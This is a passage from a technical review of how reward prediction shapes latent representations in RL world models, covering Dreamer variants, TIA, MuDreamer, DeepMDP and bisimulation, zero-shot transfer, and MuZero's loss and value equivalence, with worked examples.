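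The method also helped DreamerV3 on Atari 100K, a benchmark that allows only 400,000 frames of play in each of 26 games. The mean score rose from 108 to 136.5 per cent of human performance. About half of that rise comes from Gopher, where the score went from 4,936 to 13,043. Because the human score in Gopher is 2,412 and the random score is 258, that gain adds about 14 points to the mean across all 26 games. The median, which is better evidence of a broad gain, rose from 42 to 67 per cent. Scores fell noticeably in a few games, including Frostbite and Amidar.

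Gains were small on the standard DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, and on Crafter. Both have clean images with prominent objects, so Ma and colleagues had expected little improvement.

### Why Atari hardly needed the reward gradient

Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV2's Atari scores barely changed without reward gradients. That finding is compatible with HarmonyDream's gains, because removing a weak signal can have little effect even if strengthening it helps. If reward gradients supply 1 per cent of the training signal, removing them leaves 99 per cent in place, while multiplying them by 100 raises their share to about half.

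The size of the relevant object also matters. When an enemy fills dozens of pixels, reconstruction already trains the encoder to represent it, and a reward gradient adds little. A lever's exact angle or a small ball contributes much less to the image loss. Ma and colleagues name Breakout, Qbert and Gopher as games that depend on small objects, and DreamerV3 scored higher in all three with HarmonyDream, going from 24 to 53 in Breakout.

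DreamerV2's main Atari results also come from 200 million frames per game, 500 times as many as Atari 100K allows. With that much data, even a weak signal may be enough for an encoder to learn a small object, so a stronger reward loss could speed up learning without changing the final score much. Most of the robot tasks also give a graded reward at every step, so the reward head almost always has something to learn from, while many Atari games give points much less often.

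It is still unclear which of these differences matters most. None of these studies compared reward weights while changing only the size of an object.

### When the background fills the frame

Irrelevant detail makes the imbalance worse. In a common test, researchers replace the plain background behind a simulated robot with a video, often of traffic. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that the video covers 83 per cent of the pixels in the Cheetah task, where a two-legged robot has to run, and trained the first Dreamer on this task at half, normal and double size. Model size hardly affected scores with a plain background, but with a video, scores were much lower and rose with model size. Only the background had changed, so the video must have been taking up capacity that the smaller models needed for the robot.

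A larger model can sometimes store the background and still perform well. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested DreamerV3 on a robot arm in front of photographed rooms. They counted how many of each latent state's nearest neighbours came from the same room. When the task was lifting a cube, 41 per cent did, against about 1 per cent for an encoder that ignored the room. Yet this version of DreamerV3, with 10.5 million parameters, scored 607, while one with 0.7 million scored 435. Their own agent, VIBES, learns to predict rewards and its next latent state without reconstructing pixels. Only 8 per cent of its neighbours came from the same room, and it scored 562 with 3.3 million parameters, not significantly different from the larger DreamerV3. The rooms stayed still during an episode, which makes them much easier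 to store than a moving video.

Fu and colleagues' solution, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), uses reward to sort what the agent sees into two latent states. It runs two world models side by side:

- The task model predicts the reward from its latent state, as Dreamer does. Only this state reaches the actor and critic.
- The distractor model has a reward head as well, but it trains its latent state to make that head fail. Information that predicts reward is therefore costly to keep there.

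In TIA, the task model and the distractor model each produce an image, and a learned mask blends the two pixel by pixel into one reconstruction. The background still has to appear in the reconstruction, but the distractor model can supply it. TIA also trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image alone, because otherwise it might encode nothing and the task model would have to reconstruct everything.

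With traffic videos behind the robot, TIA scored 557 on Cheetah Run and Dreamer scored 326. On Hopper Stand, where a one-legged robot must stay upright, the scores were 596 and 184. The scores stayed about as high when Fu and colleagues switched to videos of people walking dogs. But results varied a lot between runs, and Hopper Stand was the only one of the three main control tasks where the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

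The sorting depends on two weights that Fu and colleagues had to tune for each control task. If the distractor model becomes too strong, it models the robot as well, and the actor's latent state doesn't describe the robot. This risk is greatest early in training, when a random policy earns few informative rewards to help distinguish the robot from the background. If the task model becomes too strong instead, it models the background too, and TIA becomes a smaller Dreamer.

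### MuDreamer predicts values and actions

Another option is to drop reconstruction and train the latent state on other targets, as *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) does with DreamerV3. MuDreamer still predicts rewards and episode ends, and adds two heads. The first predicts the value of the current state. The second uses the new image and the previous latent state to predict which action the agent took in between. To make that prediction possible, the encoder has to register what the action changed, such as the position of a limb. It doesn't need to register a video of passing cars in the background, which doesn't help predict the action. Batch normalisation, which rescales features across each training batch, keeps the encoder from producing the same output for every image.

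Burchi and Timofte trained MuDreamer on 20 control tasks with plain backgrounds and again with traffic videos as backgrounds, using new videos to evaluate the second setting. The DreamerV3 scores for plain backgrounds come from its developers, and those for video backgrounds come from Burchi and Timofte's reimplementation.

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | DreamerV3, video | MuDreamer, plain | MuDreamer, video |
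|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup Catch | 957 | 28 | 931 | 905 |
| Reacher Easy | 899 | 154 | 907 | 914 |
| Reacher Hard | 499 | 11 | 733 | 14 |
| Cartpole Balance Sparse | 1,000 | 18 | 1,000 | 899 |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse | 793 | 0 | 582 | 0 |
| Mean of 20 tasks | 740 | 84 | 785 | 517 |

In Cup Catch, the agent swings a small ball into a cup. When a video played behind the ball, DreamerV3 did no better than random play, while MuDreamer's performance barely dropped. In other tasks, DreamerV3's decoded images reproduced the video but lost the robot's body, while images decoded from MuDreamer's latent state kept the body and blurred the rest.

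Under distraction, MuDreamer nearly solved Cartpole Balance Sparse but never scored on Cartpole Swingup Sparse. A random policy scores about 54 on the first task, because the pole starts upright, and 0 on the second, where the agent must first swing the pole up. Until rewards arrive, neither the reward head nor the value head can train the encoder to represent what matters for the task, and action prediction was not enough to make up for this. Poor exploration could also explain the failure on Swingup, since the agent must find the reward before it can learn from it.

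The two Reacher tasks differ in the size of the target that the arm has to touch. With a plain background, DreamerV3 scored 400 points lower on the task with the smaller target, and MuDreamer scored 174 points lower. Burchi and Timofte attribute MuDreamer's advantage to the difficulty of reconstructing small objects. That can't be the full explanation, because a smaller target is also harder to hit, and DrQ-v2, an agent that has no world model and reconstructs nothing, scored 337 points lower.

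Reward and action prediction cover different parts of the scene. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose attention module selects the image regions that enter the latent state. By default, the module learns from action prediction and from similarities between consecutive frames. With a continuous video in the background, the agent scored only 391 on Reacher, because the arm's actions don't move the target. Training the module on rewards as well raised the score to 789, and it raised the score on the ball-and-cup task from 114 to 304. The default agent already had Dreamer's usual reward loss, but that loss could not train the attention module, so it had little chance to strengthen the representation of an object the module had left out.

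### When a stronger reward loss does harm

A stronger reward loss helps as long as the information that predicts reward is also what the policy needs. Fu and colleagues give an example where the two differ. If a humanoid is rewarded for moving forward, the motion of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but the agent may need the position of every limb to choose its next action. Limb positions don't improve the reward prediction once the centre of mass's motion is known, so increasing the weight of the reward loss doesn't train the model to encode them.

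Whether the limbs disappear then depends on the other losses. Suppose that encoding a detail lowers the image loss by 0.5 but raises the KL term by 0.05, because the detail is hard to predict. With equal weights, encoding it lowers the total loss. This remains true if only the reward loss is multiplied by 100, unless the latent state has no room left. HarmonyDream changes this because it also reweights the other two losses. With an average image loss of 100 and an average KL term of 3, their weights are about 0.0099 and 0.26. Encoding the detail now lowers the weighted image loss by 0.005 and raises the weighted KL term by 0.013, so the encoder does better to drop it unless it also helps predict reward. Ma and colleagues saw no such harm on the clean benchmarks. A larger reward weight is not always better, since the handle task did better with a weight of 10 than with 100.

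TIA has a similar weakness. It penalises the distractor model only for information that predicts reward. If the limbs give the reward head no new information, they can end up in the distractor model's latent state, where the actor can't use them.

MuDreamer's extra heads partly protect against this. Action prediction encourages the encoder to represent the limbs, and value prediction encourages it to keep whatever affects later rewards. On plain backgrounds, the mean score fell from 785 to 629 without the value head, to 648 without the action head, and to 505 without either. But such heads don't always make up for the lack of image reconstruction. Hauri and Zenke note that earlier agents that relied on action prediction instead did worse on Crafter than agents that reconstruct images.

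A change of task is harder to guard against. If an agent learns to fetch red blocks, its encoder may discard information about blue ones. If the reward later moves to the blue blocks, a new reward head on the old encoder may be unable to predict it. Freed and colleagues acknowledge this limit for VIBES, which has to relearn its representation when the reward changes. Reconstruction would have kept the information about the blue blocks, along with irrelevant details such as the traffic.

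## DeepMDP and what a latent shaped by reward may discard

An encoder that ignores the blue blocks can still predict every reward for fetching red ones. In *DeepMDP*, Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) worked out how far an agent can misjudge the value of its actions when it relies on a simplified latent state like this. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an environment, in which the current state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each possible next state.

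DeepMDP trains an encoder, a reward head and a dynamics model on two losses, without reconstruction. The reward loss is the absolute difference between true and predicted reward. The consistency loss is the distance between the latent state predicted by the dynamics model and the encoding of the next observation. If transitions are random, the consistency loss compares two probability distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

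### From small losses to a value error

For a policy that chooses actions from the latent state, Gelada and colleagues proved that

|Q(s, a) − Q̄(z, a)| ≤ (L_R + γ · K · L_P) / (1 − γ).

- Q(s, a) is the true expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Q̄(z, a) is the same quantity computed inside the model, starting from the encoding z of s.
- L_R is the largest reward loss over all states and actions, and L_P is the largest consistency loss.
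- γ is the discount factor.
- K limits how steeply the model's values can change. Two latent states at distance d may differ in value by at most K · d.

The proof bounds the error over one step. Let e be the largest value error. The predicted reward is off by at most L_R. The predicted next latent state is off by at most L_P, which changes its value by at most K · L_P, and the value of the correct next latent state may be off by up to e. The discount applies to both future errors, so e ≤ L_R + γ · (K · L_P + e). Solving for e gives the bound.

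With L_R = 0.01, L_P = 0.02, K = 5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is (0.01 + 0.099) / 0.01 = 10.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can't exceed 100, so the model's values are off by at most about 11 per cent of the maximum. The reward loss contributes 1 of the 10.9 and the consistency loss contributes the rest. A related theorem limits how much two states can differ in true value if the encoder maps them to the same latent state. With these numbers the limit is 21.8, and it is zero if both losses are zero.

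A K of 5 is a demanding assumption. Gelada and colleagues showed that, for the model's optimal policy, K is at most K_R / (1 − γ · K_P), where K_R is the steepness of the reward head and K_P is the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics model can multiply the distance between two latent states. They assume that γ · K_P is below 1. If K_R is 1, a K of 5 requires K_P to be about 0.81, so any two latent states must move closer together by at least about a fifth at every step. If the dynamics model preserves distances, K can be 100. The bound then becomes 199, which is uninformative when returns can't exceed 100.

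Nobody can measure the largest loss over all states of a complex game. A second version of the bound uses average losses, which an agent can estimate from data, and limits the average value error. But the average must be over the states and actions that the policy visits, and the values may still be wrong in states it rarely reaches. An actor that improves inside the model may visit new states, and low losses on old data then guarantee little about the value error.

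Gelada and colleagues extended the value bound to other measures of distance and argued that it also covers models trained with a KL divergence. The bound is very loose for a model like DreamerV3, which stops reducing the divergence once it falls below one nat. At one nat, the two distributions can differ on up to 71 per cent of their probability. With values of up to 100 and γ = 0.99, the bound comes to about 7,000.

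### Four tracks that look like one

Gelada and colleagues built DonutWorld to find out which states a DeepMDP treats as alike. In this environment, an agent earns reward for moving clockwise around a ring-shaped track. The agent sees a 32 by 32 greyscale image, but two coordinates fully describe its position, so the researchers gave the latent state two dimensions. The DeepMDP's latent states reflected the agent's position on the track. An autoencoder, which learns only to reconstruct the image, arranged its latent states less meaningfully, even when its reconstructions were nearly perfect.

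They then put four identical tracks side by side and started the agent on a random one, with no way to cross to another. DeepMDP encoded the same position on different tracks almost identically. The latent state had dropped which track the agent was on, which is plain to see in the image but makes no difference to any future reward.

On Atari, Gelada and colleagues added the two losses to C51, a model-free agent that predicts a probability distribution over returns. Scores improved almost consistently across 60 games, with three seeds per game. Predicting the next latent state helped more than reconstructing the current frame or predicting the next one. C51's encoder also learns from returns, unlike DreamerV2's, so it depends less on reconstruction.

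However, the Atari gains are weak evidence that reward prediction helps. When Gelada and colleagues tested the two losses separately, the consistency loss alone did as well as both together. On Seaquest, adding only the reward loss made performance drop sharply.

### A lever and a lamp

The four tracks are an example of bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. The definition is recursive because the same rule decides which next states count as equivalent. The grouping that satisfies it with the fewest groups lets an encoder discard the most information without losing anything the task requires.

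Suppose a robot is in a room with a lever that is down or up and a lamp that is off or on. It can flip the lever, press the lamp's switch, or wait. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the lever up, and 0 otherwise.

| State | Reward | After moving the lever | After pressing the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, off | 0 | Up, off | Down, on |
| Down, on | 0 | Up, on | Down, off |
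| Up, off | 1 | Down, off | Up, on |
| Up, on | 1 | Down, on | Up, off |

The two states with the lever down give the same reward, and each action takes both to the same lever position. The same is true of the two states with the lever up, so the four states merge into two. A latent state with a single number, 0 for down and 1 for up, brings both DeepMDP losses to zero.

Now suppose the reward changes after training, and the robot earns 1 when the lamp is on. A new reward head receives the same input for "up, on" and "up, off", so it has to predict the same reward for both. If the lamp is on half the time, the best prediction under squared error is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. A larger head or more recorded rewards can't fix this, because the encoder has removed the lamp's state.

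Suppose the reward is the original one, but the lever can move only while the lamp is on. Moving the lever then works from "down, on" and fails from "down, off", so these two states no longer lead to equivalent ones. The same is true of the two states with the lever up, so all four states are distinct again.

The immediate reward still depends on the lever alone, so a single-step reward loss would not train the encoder to represent the lamp, but the consistency loss does. If the latent state contains only the lever's position, then when the robot tries to move the lever from "down", the next latent value is 1 or 0 depending on the lamp, and a prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5 each time. For its next value to be predictable, the latent state has to include whatever affects the lever, whatever affects those things, and so on.

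Under exact bisimulation, two states are either equivalent or not, and a tiny difference in reward is enough to separate them. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) replaced this with a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and grows with the differences in their rewards and likely next states. Gelada and colleagues used this distance to show that when both DeepMDP losses are small, states with similar encodings are close to bisimilar.

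The theorem limits which states can share an encoding, but bisimilar states don't have to share one. In the room where the lamp affects nothing, a latent state with one number for the lever and another for the lamp also brings both losses to zero, because the lamp is perfectly predictable. As with the humanoid's limbs, whether the latent state leaves out the lamp depends on what else shapes that state.

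### When every reward is zero

If the robot has never moved the lever up, every recorded reward is 0. All the states it has seen fit into a single group, and an encoder that gives the same output for every observation has zero reward loss and zero consistency loss. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves a version of this for methods that train distances between latent states to match bisimulation distances. Merging all the states is harmless if no reward exists, because all actions are then equally good, but if the agent just hasn't found the reward yet, the encoder may discard the details that would help find it.

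Training can pull the encoder toward a constant latent state even when rewards vary. In DonutWorld, the encoder stayed near this easily found solution at first, and the reward loss remained large. After a few thousand steps, it moved to a solution with slightly higher consistency loss but much better reward predictions.

On Atari, Gelada and colleagues trained an encoder only on the DeepMDP losses, with an added penalty for errors at the end of an episode. C51 learned from the latent states without sending gradients back to the encoder. The latent states all collapsed to zero, and larger batches, meant to contain more varied rewards, did not solve the problem. The agent performed as well as one with a random, untrained encoder only after Gelada and colleagues added reconstruction.

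Many agents, like Dreamer-CDP, use a stop-gradient against this collapse. Suppose the observation is a single number x, the next observation is x′, the latent state is w · x, and the dynamics model multiplies it by θ. The consistency loss is the average of (θwx − wx′)², which equals w² times the average of (θx − x′)². If the gradient reaches w in both places, a smaller w always reduces the loss unless the predictions are already perfect, so w shrinks towards zero. With a stop-gradient on the target wx′, the derivative with respect to w becomes

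2θw · average of x(θx − x′).

This average is zero when θ is the least-squares fit of x′ to x, so w stays at its initial value as long as the dynamics model remains fitted to the encoder's current output.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, proved the general version for linear encoders and dynamics models, and tested neural networks on simulated robots. They measured the rank of a batch of latent states, which is the number of independent directions the states span. With 50 dimensions available, the rank fell sharply when gradients could flow through the target, and returns fell too. A stop-gradient reduced both problems. On 20 small grid-world tasks, however, rank also fell with an ordinary stop-gradient, and only a slowly updated copy of the encoder preserved it. Even a high rank doesn't guarantee that any of the directions describes the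 lamp.

Reconstruction rules out a constant latent state more directly. Predicting actions, as MuDreamer does, can also help before any reward arrives. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) bases its version of bisimulation on what the agent can control instead of on reward. In the room, pressing the switch differs from waiting only in its effect on the lamp, so an encoder must represent the lamp to tell these actions apart.

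*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) keeps reward in the distance but compares random samples from a learned reward predictor instead of the recorded rewards, so two states can stay apart even if both recorded rewards are 0. The paper proves that the distance doesn't collapse, but a difference that comes from the predictor's uncertainty need not correspond to anything useful, such as the position of the lever.

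### Which losses guarantee what

Ni and colleagues also sorted representations by what an agent can predict from them. The table applies their results to the lamp that affects nothing, assuming that the latent state meets every listed target exactly.

| What the latent state predicts | What it must contain | The lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Next latent state | Nothing, since a constant suffices | May disappear |
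| Optimal values | Enough to choose the best action | May disappear |
| Reward and next latent state | Enough to predict rewards and optimal values | May disappear |
| Optimal values and next latent state | Enough to predict rewards and optimal values | May disappear |
| Reward and next observation | Enough to predict rewards, values and observations | Stays if visible |

The fourth row contains no reward loss. Ni and colleagues proved that the reward follows from the other two predictions:

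reward = Q(z, a) − γ · average of the best Q at the next latent state.

The reward for an action can be calculated from the action's value and the value of the next state. With the lever up and a discount of 0.9, for example, waiting forever is worth 10 and leads to a state also worth 10, so the reward must be 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. This may explain why DeepMDP's consistency loss was enough on Atari, where C51 already learned about returns. A separate reward head may add little to the representation once an agent predicts both values and next latent states well, though an agent that plans still needs predicted rewards. Ni and colleagues leave MuZero unclassified because it predicts rewards and values but has no consistency loss.

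In their experiments, the best target depended on the task. When they added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation of the simulated robots, agents that predicted the next observation got worse much faster than agents that predicted the next latent state. An agent trained only on values did even worse, so an encoder that doesn't have to predict the noise can evidently still be slow to learn to ignore it.

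The grid-world tasks gave a reward only for success. On these tasks, predicting the next observation worked best on average, followed by predicting the next latent state, and training on values alone was worse than either. An encoder trained on rewards and next latent states, with no gradient from the values, did much worse than one trained on values and next latent states. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend predicting latent states when tasks are noisy and predicting observations when rewards are sparse. They did not test agents that learn from images.

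### From walking to running

DeepMDP allows an encoder to merge bisimilar states, and Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder to do so in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains the distance between two observations' latent states to match the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between their predicted next latent states. If two observations differ only in a lamp that affects nothing, their target distance is zero.

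On control tasks with plain backgrounds, an agent that reconstructs images generally scored best. When Zhang and colleagues put natural videos behind the robot, DBC did substantially better. In a simulated highway drive, DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 107 for DeepMDP and 123 for an agent without a separate representation loss. DeepMDP's crashes were milder, however, and the driving comparison used only three seeds.

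They also tested a change of reward by training an encoder on a walking task, freezing it, and training new policies to stand and to run. The walking encoder was good enough for both. Their theory explains this result, because the latent state has to retain everything that influences the original reward, now or later, and running depends on many of the same factors as walking. By the same argument, they expect the walking encoder to be inadequate for a task of picking up objects, because the objects have no effect on walking. They did not test this harder change, which resembles the switch from the lever to the lamp.

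### Learning the world first and the reward later

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, avoided the problem by keeping task rewards out of the first stage of training. Their agent, Plan2Explore, builds on the first Dreamer and keeps its image reconstruction. Like Simulus, it explores by seeking states where its predictions disagree. In Plan2Explore, these predictions come from five small networks that each predict the features of the next image. When the agent later receives a reward function, it fits a new reward head to its stored experience and trains an actor in imagination, without acting in the environment again.

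On a range of control tasks, this agent performed nearly as well as a Dreamer that had received rewards throughout. The backgrounds were plain, so reconstruction put few irrelevant details into the latent state. Success also depends on what the agent saw while exploring. If its stored experience never includes the lamp switched on, the new head has no example of the reward to learn from, even if the latent state could represent it.

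Later work often fits the new reward with a much simpler head. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that learn features and a family of policies from data without rewards. These methods then express a new reward as a weighted sum of the features and use the weights to select a policy. In 2023 results cited by the paper, such policies reached about 80 per cent of the performance of agents trained fully on each task.

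If the features are the lever and the lamp, a linear head can express a reward for the lamp with a weight of 0 on the lever and 1 on the lamp. It can't express a reward of 1 only when the lever is up and the lamp is on, because that reward is not a weighted sum of the two features. With all four states equally common, the best linear fit, including a constant, predicts 0.75 when both conditions hold, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. The features contain enough information to predict the reward exactly, and a reward head with several layers, such as Dreamer's, could do so. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) addresses such errors by training a small extra critic during a few episodes of the new task.

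*TD-JEPA* (2025), which learns features by predicting latent states without task rewards, provides the closest test of a frozen encoder. On image-based control tasks, the pretrained agents learned from newly labelled rewards much faster than agents that started from scratch, and the encoder often needed no further training. This is encouraging because the comparison used tasks with a large gap between policies selected without further training and those trained on the task.

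Fitting the head still requires labelled data. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) labels 100,000 stored transitions with each new reward. On one benchmark, it uses a more frequent reward signal for this step instead of a success indicator, which suggests that rare rewards are also a problem for a head trained after the encoder.

Another approach is to train the agent on many randomly generated rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such methods "pseudo reward-free" because these rewards carry no information about the agent's later tasks. Some of them may depend on the lamp, which would make the encoder more likely to represent it.

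*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) instead divides the latent state. The reward head reads only a set of symbolic components, while reconstruction can draw on the rest. The agent can then adapt to a new reward without further interaction with the environment, if that reward depends on the same symbols. To adapt this way to a reward for switching on the lamp, the agent would already need a symbol for the lamp.

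## MuZero and a latent trained without reconstruction

Plan2Explore learns a world model first and fits a reward head afterwards. MuZero instead trains its latent state from the start, and only to predict rewards, values and choices of move. No loss compares the latent state with an image or with the encoding of a later observation, so the encoder isn't trained to keep information that doesn't help with those predictions.

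### One training step

Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero on short stretches of stored play. In Atari, a training step runs as follows:

1. The agent draws a moment from its stored games. It favours moments at which the search's value estimate was far from the return that followed, and it reweights the loss to correct for this preference.
2. The encoder turns the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions into a latent state, a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell.
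3. The dynamics model takes this latent state and the action that the agent played next, and outputs a reward and a new latent state. It then repeats this for the next four recorded actions.
4. A prediction network reads a value and a policy (a probability for each action) from the encoded state and from each of the five unrolled states.
5. The loss compares each predicted reward with the recorded one, and each value with a target built from ten recorded rewards and a later search estimate. It compares each policy with the proportion of visits that the search gave to each action at that moment.
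6. Backpropagation sends the summed error back through the whole unroll and into the encoder.

For an unroll of K steps, the loss is

loss = Σ (reward loss + value loss + policy loss) + c · ‖θ‖².

The sum runs over the encoded state and the K unrolled states, and the last term penalises large network weights. The encoded state has no predicted reward, so a five-step unroll gives five reward errors, six value errors and six policy errors.

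Schrittwieser and colleagues multiply each head's loss by 1/K for an unroll of K steps, so that a longer unroll doesn't produce a larger total gradient. They also halve the gradient each time it passes back through the start of the dynamics model.

The halving gives nearer rewards more influence on the encoder. Suppose that without it, each of the five reward errors would send the encoder a gradient of size 1, all in the same direction, for a total of 5. With the halving, the error at the first step contributes 1/2 and the error at the fifth contributes 1/32, for a total of 0.97. More than half of the encoder's reward gradient then comes from the next reward. Later rewards also affect the encoder through the value targets for earlier steps, which include them.

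The unrolled states resemble those in the search, but they have reward targets only for the actions that the agent took. Suppose it played left, left, fire, and scored on the third step. The loss can compare the predicted rewards for that sequence with 0, 0 and 1, but the stored game doesn't include what right, left, fire would have earned.

Atari has 18 actions, so there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five actions, and each stored moment supplies rewards for only one of them. The agent relies on generalisation for the rest. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that the model is less accurate for policies that differ more from the one that collected the data.

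Unlike Dreamer, MuZero also has no head that predicts when an episode ends. Training instead treats the end of a game as a state that repeats forever. The search can therefore run past the end, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

### What each loss requires

The reward loss trains the latent state to keep only information that helps predict rewards over the next few steps. The value loss also trains it to keep information that matters later, as in the example of the key and the door. The policy loss adds information that affects which move the search ranks highest.

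In chess, as in all its board games, MuZero drops the reward loss and trains on only the value and policy losses. The only reward in chess comes with the final move. In a game of 80 moves, counting both players, a five-move unroll reaches the end from only the last five positions. From the other 75, every reward target would be 0, so a head that always predicted 0 would have almost no loss. The value prediction at every position is still trained on the final result (−1, 0 or 1), so every position in a decisive game has a nonzero value target.

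The value loss can train the encoder to keep information that the current board doesn't show. A chess game can end in a draw because a position has occurred three times, so two identical boards can have different values. MuZero's encoder therefore receives the last 100 board positions, and it has to retain the relevant history to predict both values correctly.

A value is only one number, however. White's chances may be equally good in two chess positions even though the best move is to castle in one and to retreat the queen in the other. The value loss alone would let the encoder merge these positions, but the policy loss would prevent that. In Go, the policy target is a distribution over 362 moves (361 points and a pass), so it can separate many positions that have the same value.

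Trained without any reward gradient, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, searching with its learned model worked about as well as searching with the real rules, even at ten seconds per move, about 100 times the search time used in training. Training on value and policy can therefore produce a latent state that supports deep planning.

In Atari, where the reward loss is active, extra search helped much less and its benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model is less accurate there. Their ablations vary the amount of search and replace the whole training objective, but don't remove the reward loss alone, so its contribution in Atari is unknown. The relative weights of the losses seem to matter. For a version that learned from 100 times fewer Atari frames, Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the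 weight of the value loss to 0.25, partly to avoid overfitting, and left the reward and policy losses at 1.

### Value equivalence

A model can be wrong about most of the world and still be good for choosing actions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Planning methods repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which computes a new value for a state from the next reward and the value of the next state:

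new value = expected reward + γ · expected v(next state).

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions v, if this update gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 and leads to state A or state B with equal probability. If v is 4 at A and 8 at B, and γ is 0.9, the update gives 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. A model that gives the same reward but always leads to a third state C, where v is 6, also gives 6.4. It is value equivalent for this v, although it never predicts the right next state. If the model must also match the environment for a second function that is 0 at A, 10 at B and 2 at C, it no longer qualifies, because the expected value of the next state is 5 in the environment but 2 in the model.

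Each new policy or function can rule out more models, and using all policies and functions leaves only a perfect model. With 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 360 degrees of freedom. A bound proved by Grimm and colleagues implies that four independent policies and five independent functions leave at most 200 of these, and that the same policies with ten independent functions leave none.

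Training the latent without reconstruction matters most when the model is too small to represent the whole environment. Grimm and colleagues proved that fitting such a model to predict next states as well as possible can miss a value-equivalent model that the same network can represent. This is an argument against using limited capacity for reconstruction.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler requirement. The model has to give each policy in the set its true value in every state, and no other functions matter. Even when the set contains all policies, many models can meet this requirement, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the environment. In a grid world with four rooms, one such model had diagonal transitions, which are impossible in the environment, but still gave the right values. Unlike bisimulation, which is about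 which states may share an encoding, this principle is about which models are good enough once the agent has a representation.

The definition doesn't require correct rewards either. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 with a reward of 0, and state 2 leads to the end with a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, their values are 0.9 and 1. A model could instead predict a jump from state 1 straight to the end with a reward of 0.9. Both values would still be correct, because the false reward compensates for the false transition. MuZero's reward loss penalises this, since it compares the predicted 0.9 with the recorded 0. The loss therefore requires more than value equivalence, but only along the recorded actions.

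Grimm and colleagues also connected the principle to MuZero. They simplified its loss by using squared errors and dropping the policy term, assumed that errors in the value function are smooth, and proved that

(value-equivalence error)² ≤ C · average MuZero loss.

A MuZero loss of zero would therefore mean that the model gives the right values. But the guarantee is weak for realistic losses. With MuZero's Atari settings, C is at least 4,700, so an average loss of 0.01 only guarantees an error below about 7.

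The result also covers only the policy that collected the data. To guarantee optimal planning, the model has to be right for all deterministic policies, and an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has more than a million of them. Grimm and colleagues took a small step towards this by storing past policies with their value functions and also training the model on those values. This gave MuZero a small but significant gain in median score over 57 Atari games. They note that a replay buffer with games from past policies may provide some of the same benefit.

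### A loss that favours too little randomness

The learned model should be value equivalent, but minimising the loss doesn't always make it so. A loss is calibrated if only correct solutions minimise it. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that MuZero's loss is not calibrated when the dynamics model samples the next latent state from a distribution. They rate the loss as calibrated for deterministic dynamics models, such as the original MuZero's, even in random environments.

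Suppose the environment leads to state B, worth 8, with probability 0.7 and to state A, worth 4, with probability 0.3, so the true average value is 6.8. The model also samples either A or B, and it can learn any probability for B. At each training step, the loss is the squared difference between the value of the state the model sampled and the value of the state that actually followed, which is 16 if the two states differ and 0 if they match.

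| Model's probability of B | Chance of a mismatch | Average loss | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.42 | 6.72 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 4.80 | 8 |

The model that always predicts B has the lower loss, even though its prediction is 1.2 too high, because the average loss includes the variance of the model's own values. Training therefore reduces this variance even when it matches the environment's actual randomness.

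Voelcker and colleagues correct this by sampling the model at least twice from the same state, estimating the variance of the sampled values and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the variance is 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 3.36 for the correct model and 0 for the other model. The corrected losses are 3.36 and 4.80, so the correct model has the lower loss. An agent can sample its own model repeatedly from the same state, while the environment normally provides only one next state per action.

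A second error affects the value function, even if the model is perfect. When the model samples A but the environment went to B, MuZero's loss trains the value of A towards the return that followed B. On average, A and B both get a target of 6.8, so the value function no longer distinguishes the good outcome from the bad one. The variance correction doesn't fully fix this, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary value loss for the value function.

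The same algebra applies to a reward head that reads a sampled latent state. If a random event decides whether the agent scores, the model can sample a miss when the recorded outcome was a hit, and training again favours a model with too little randomness. But Voelcker and colleagues analyse only the values, and use the true reward function in their small test problems.

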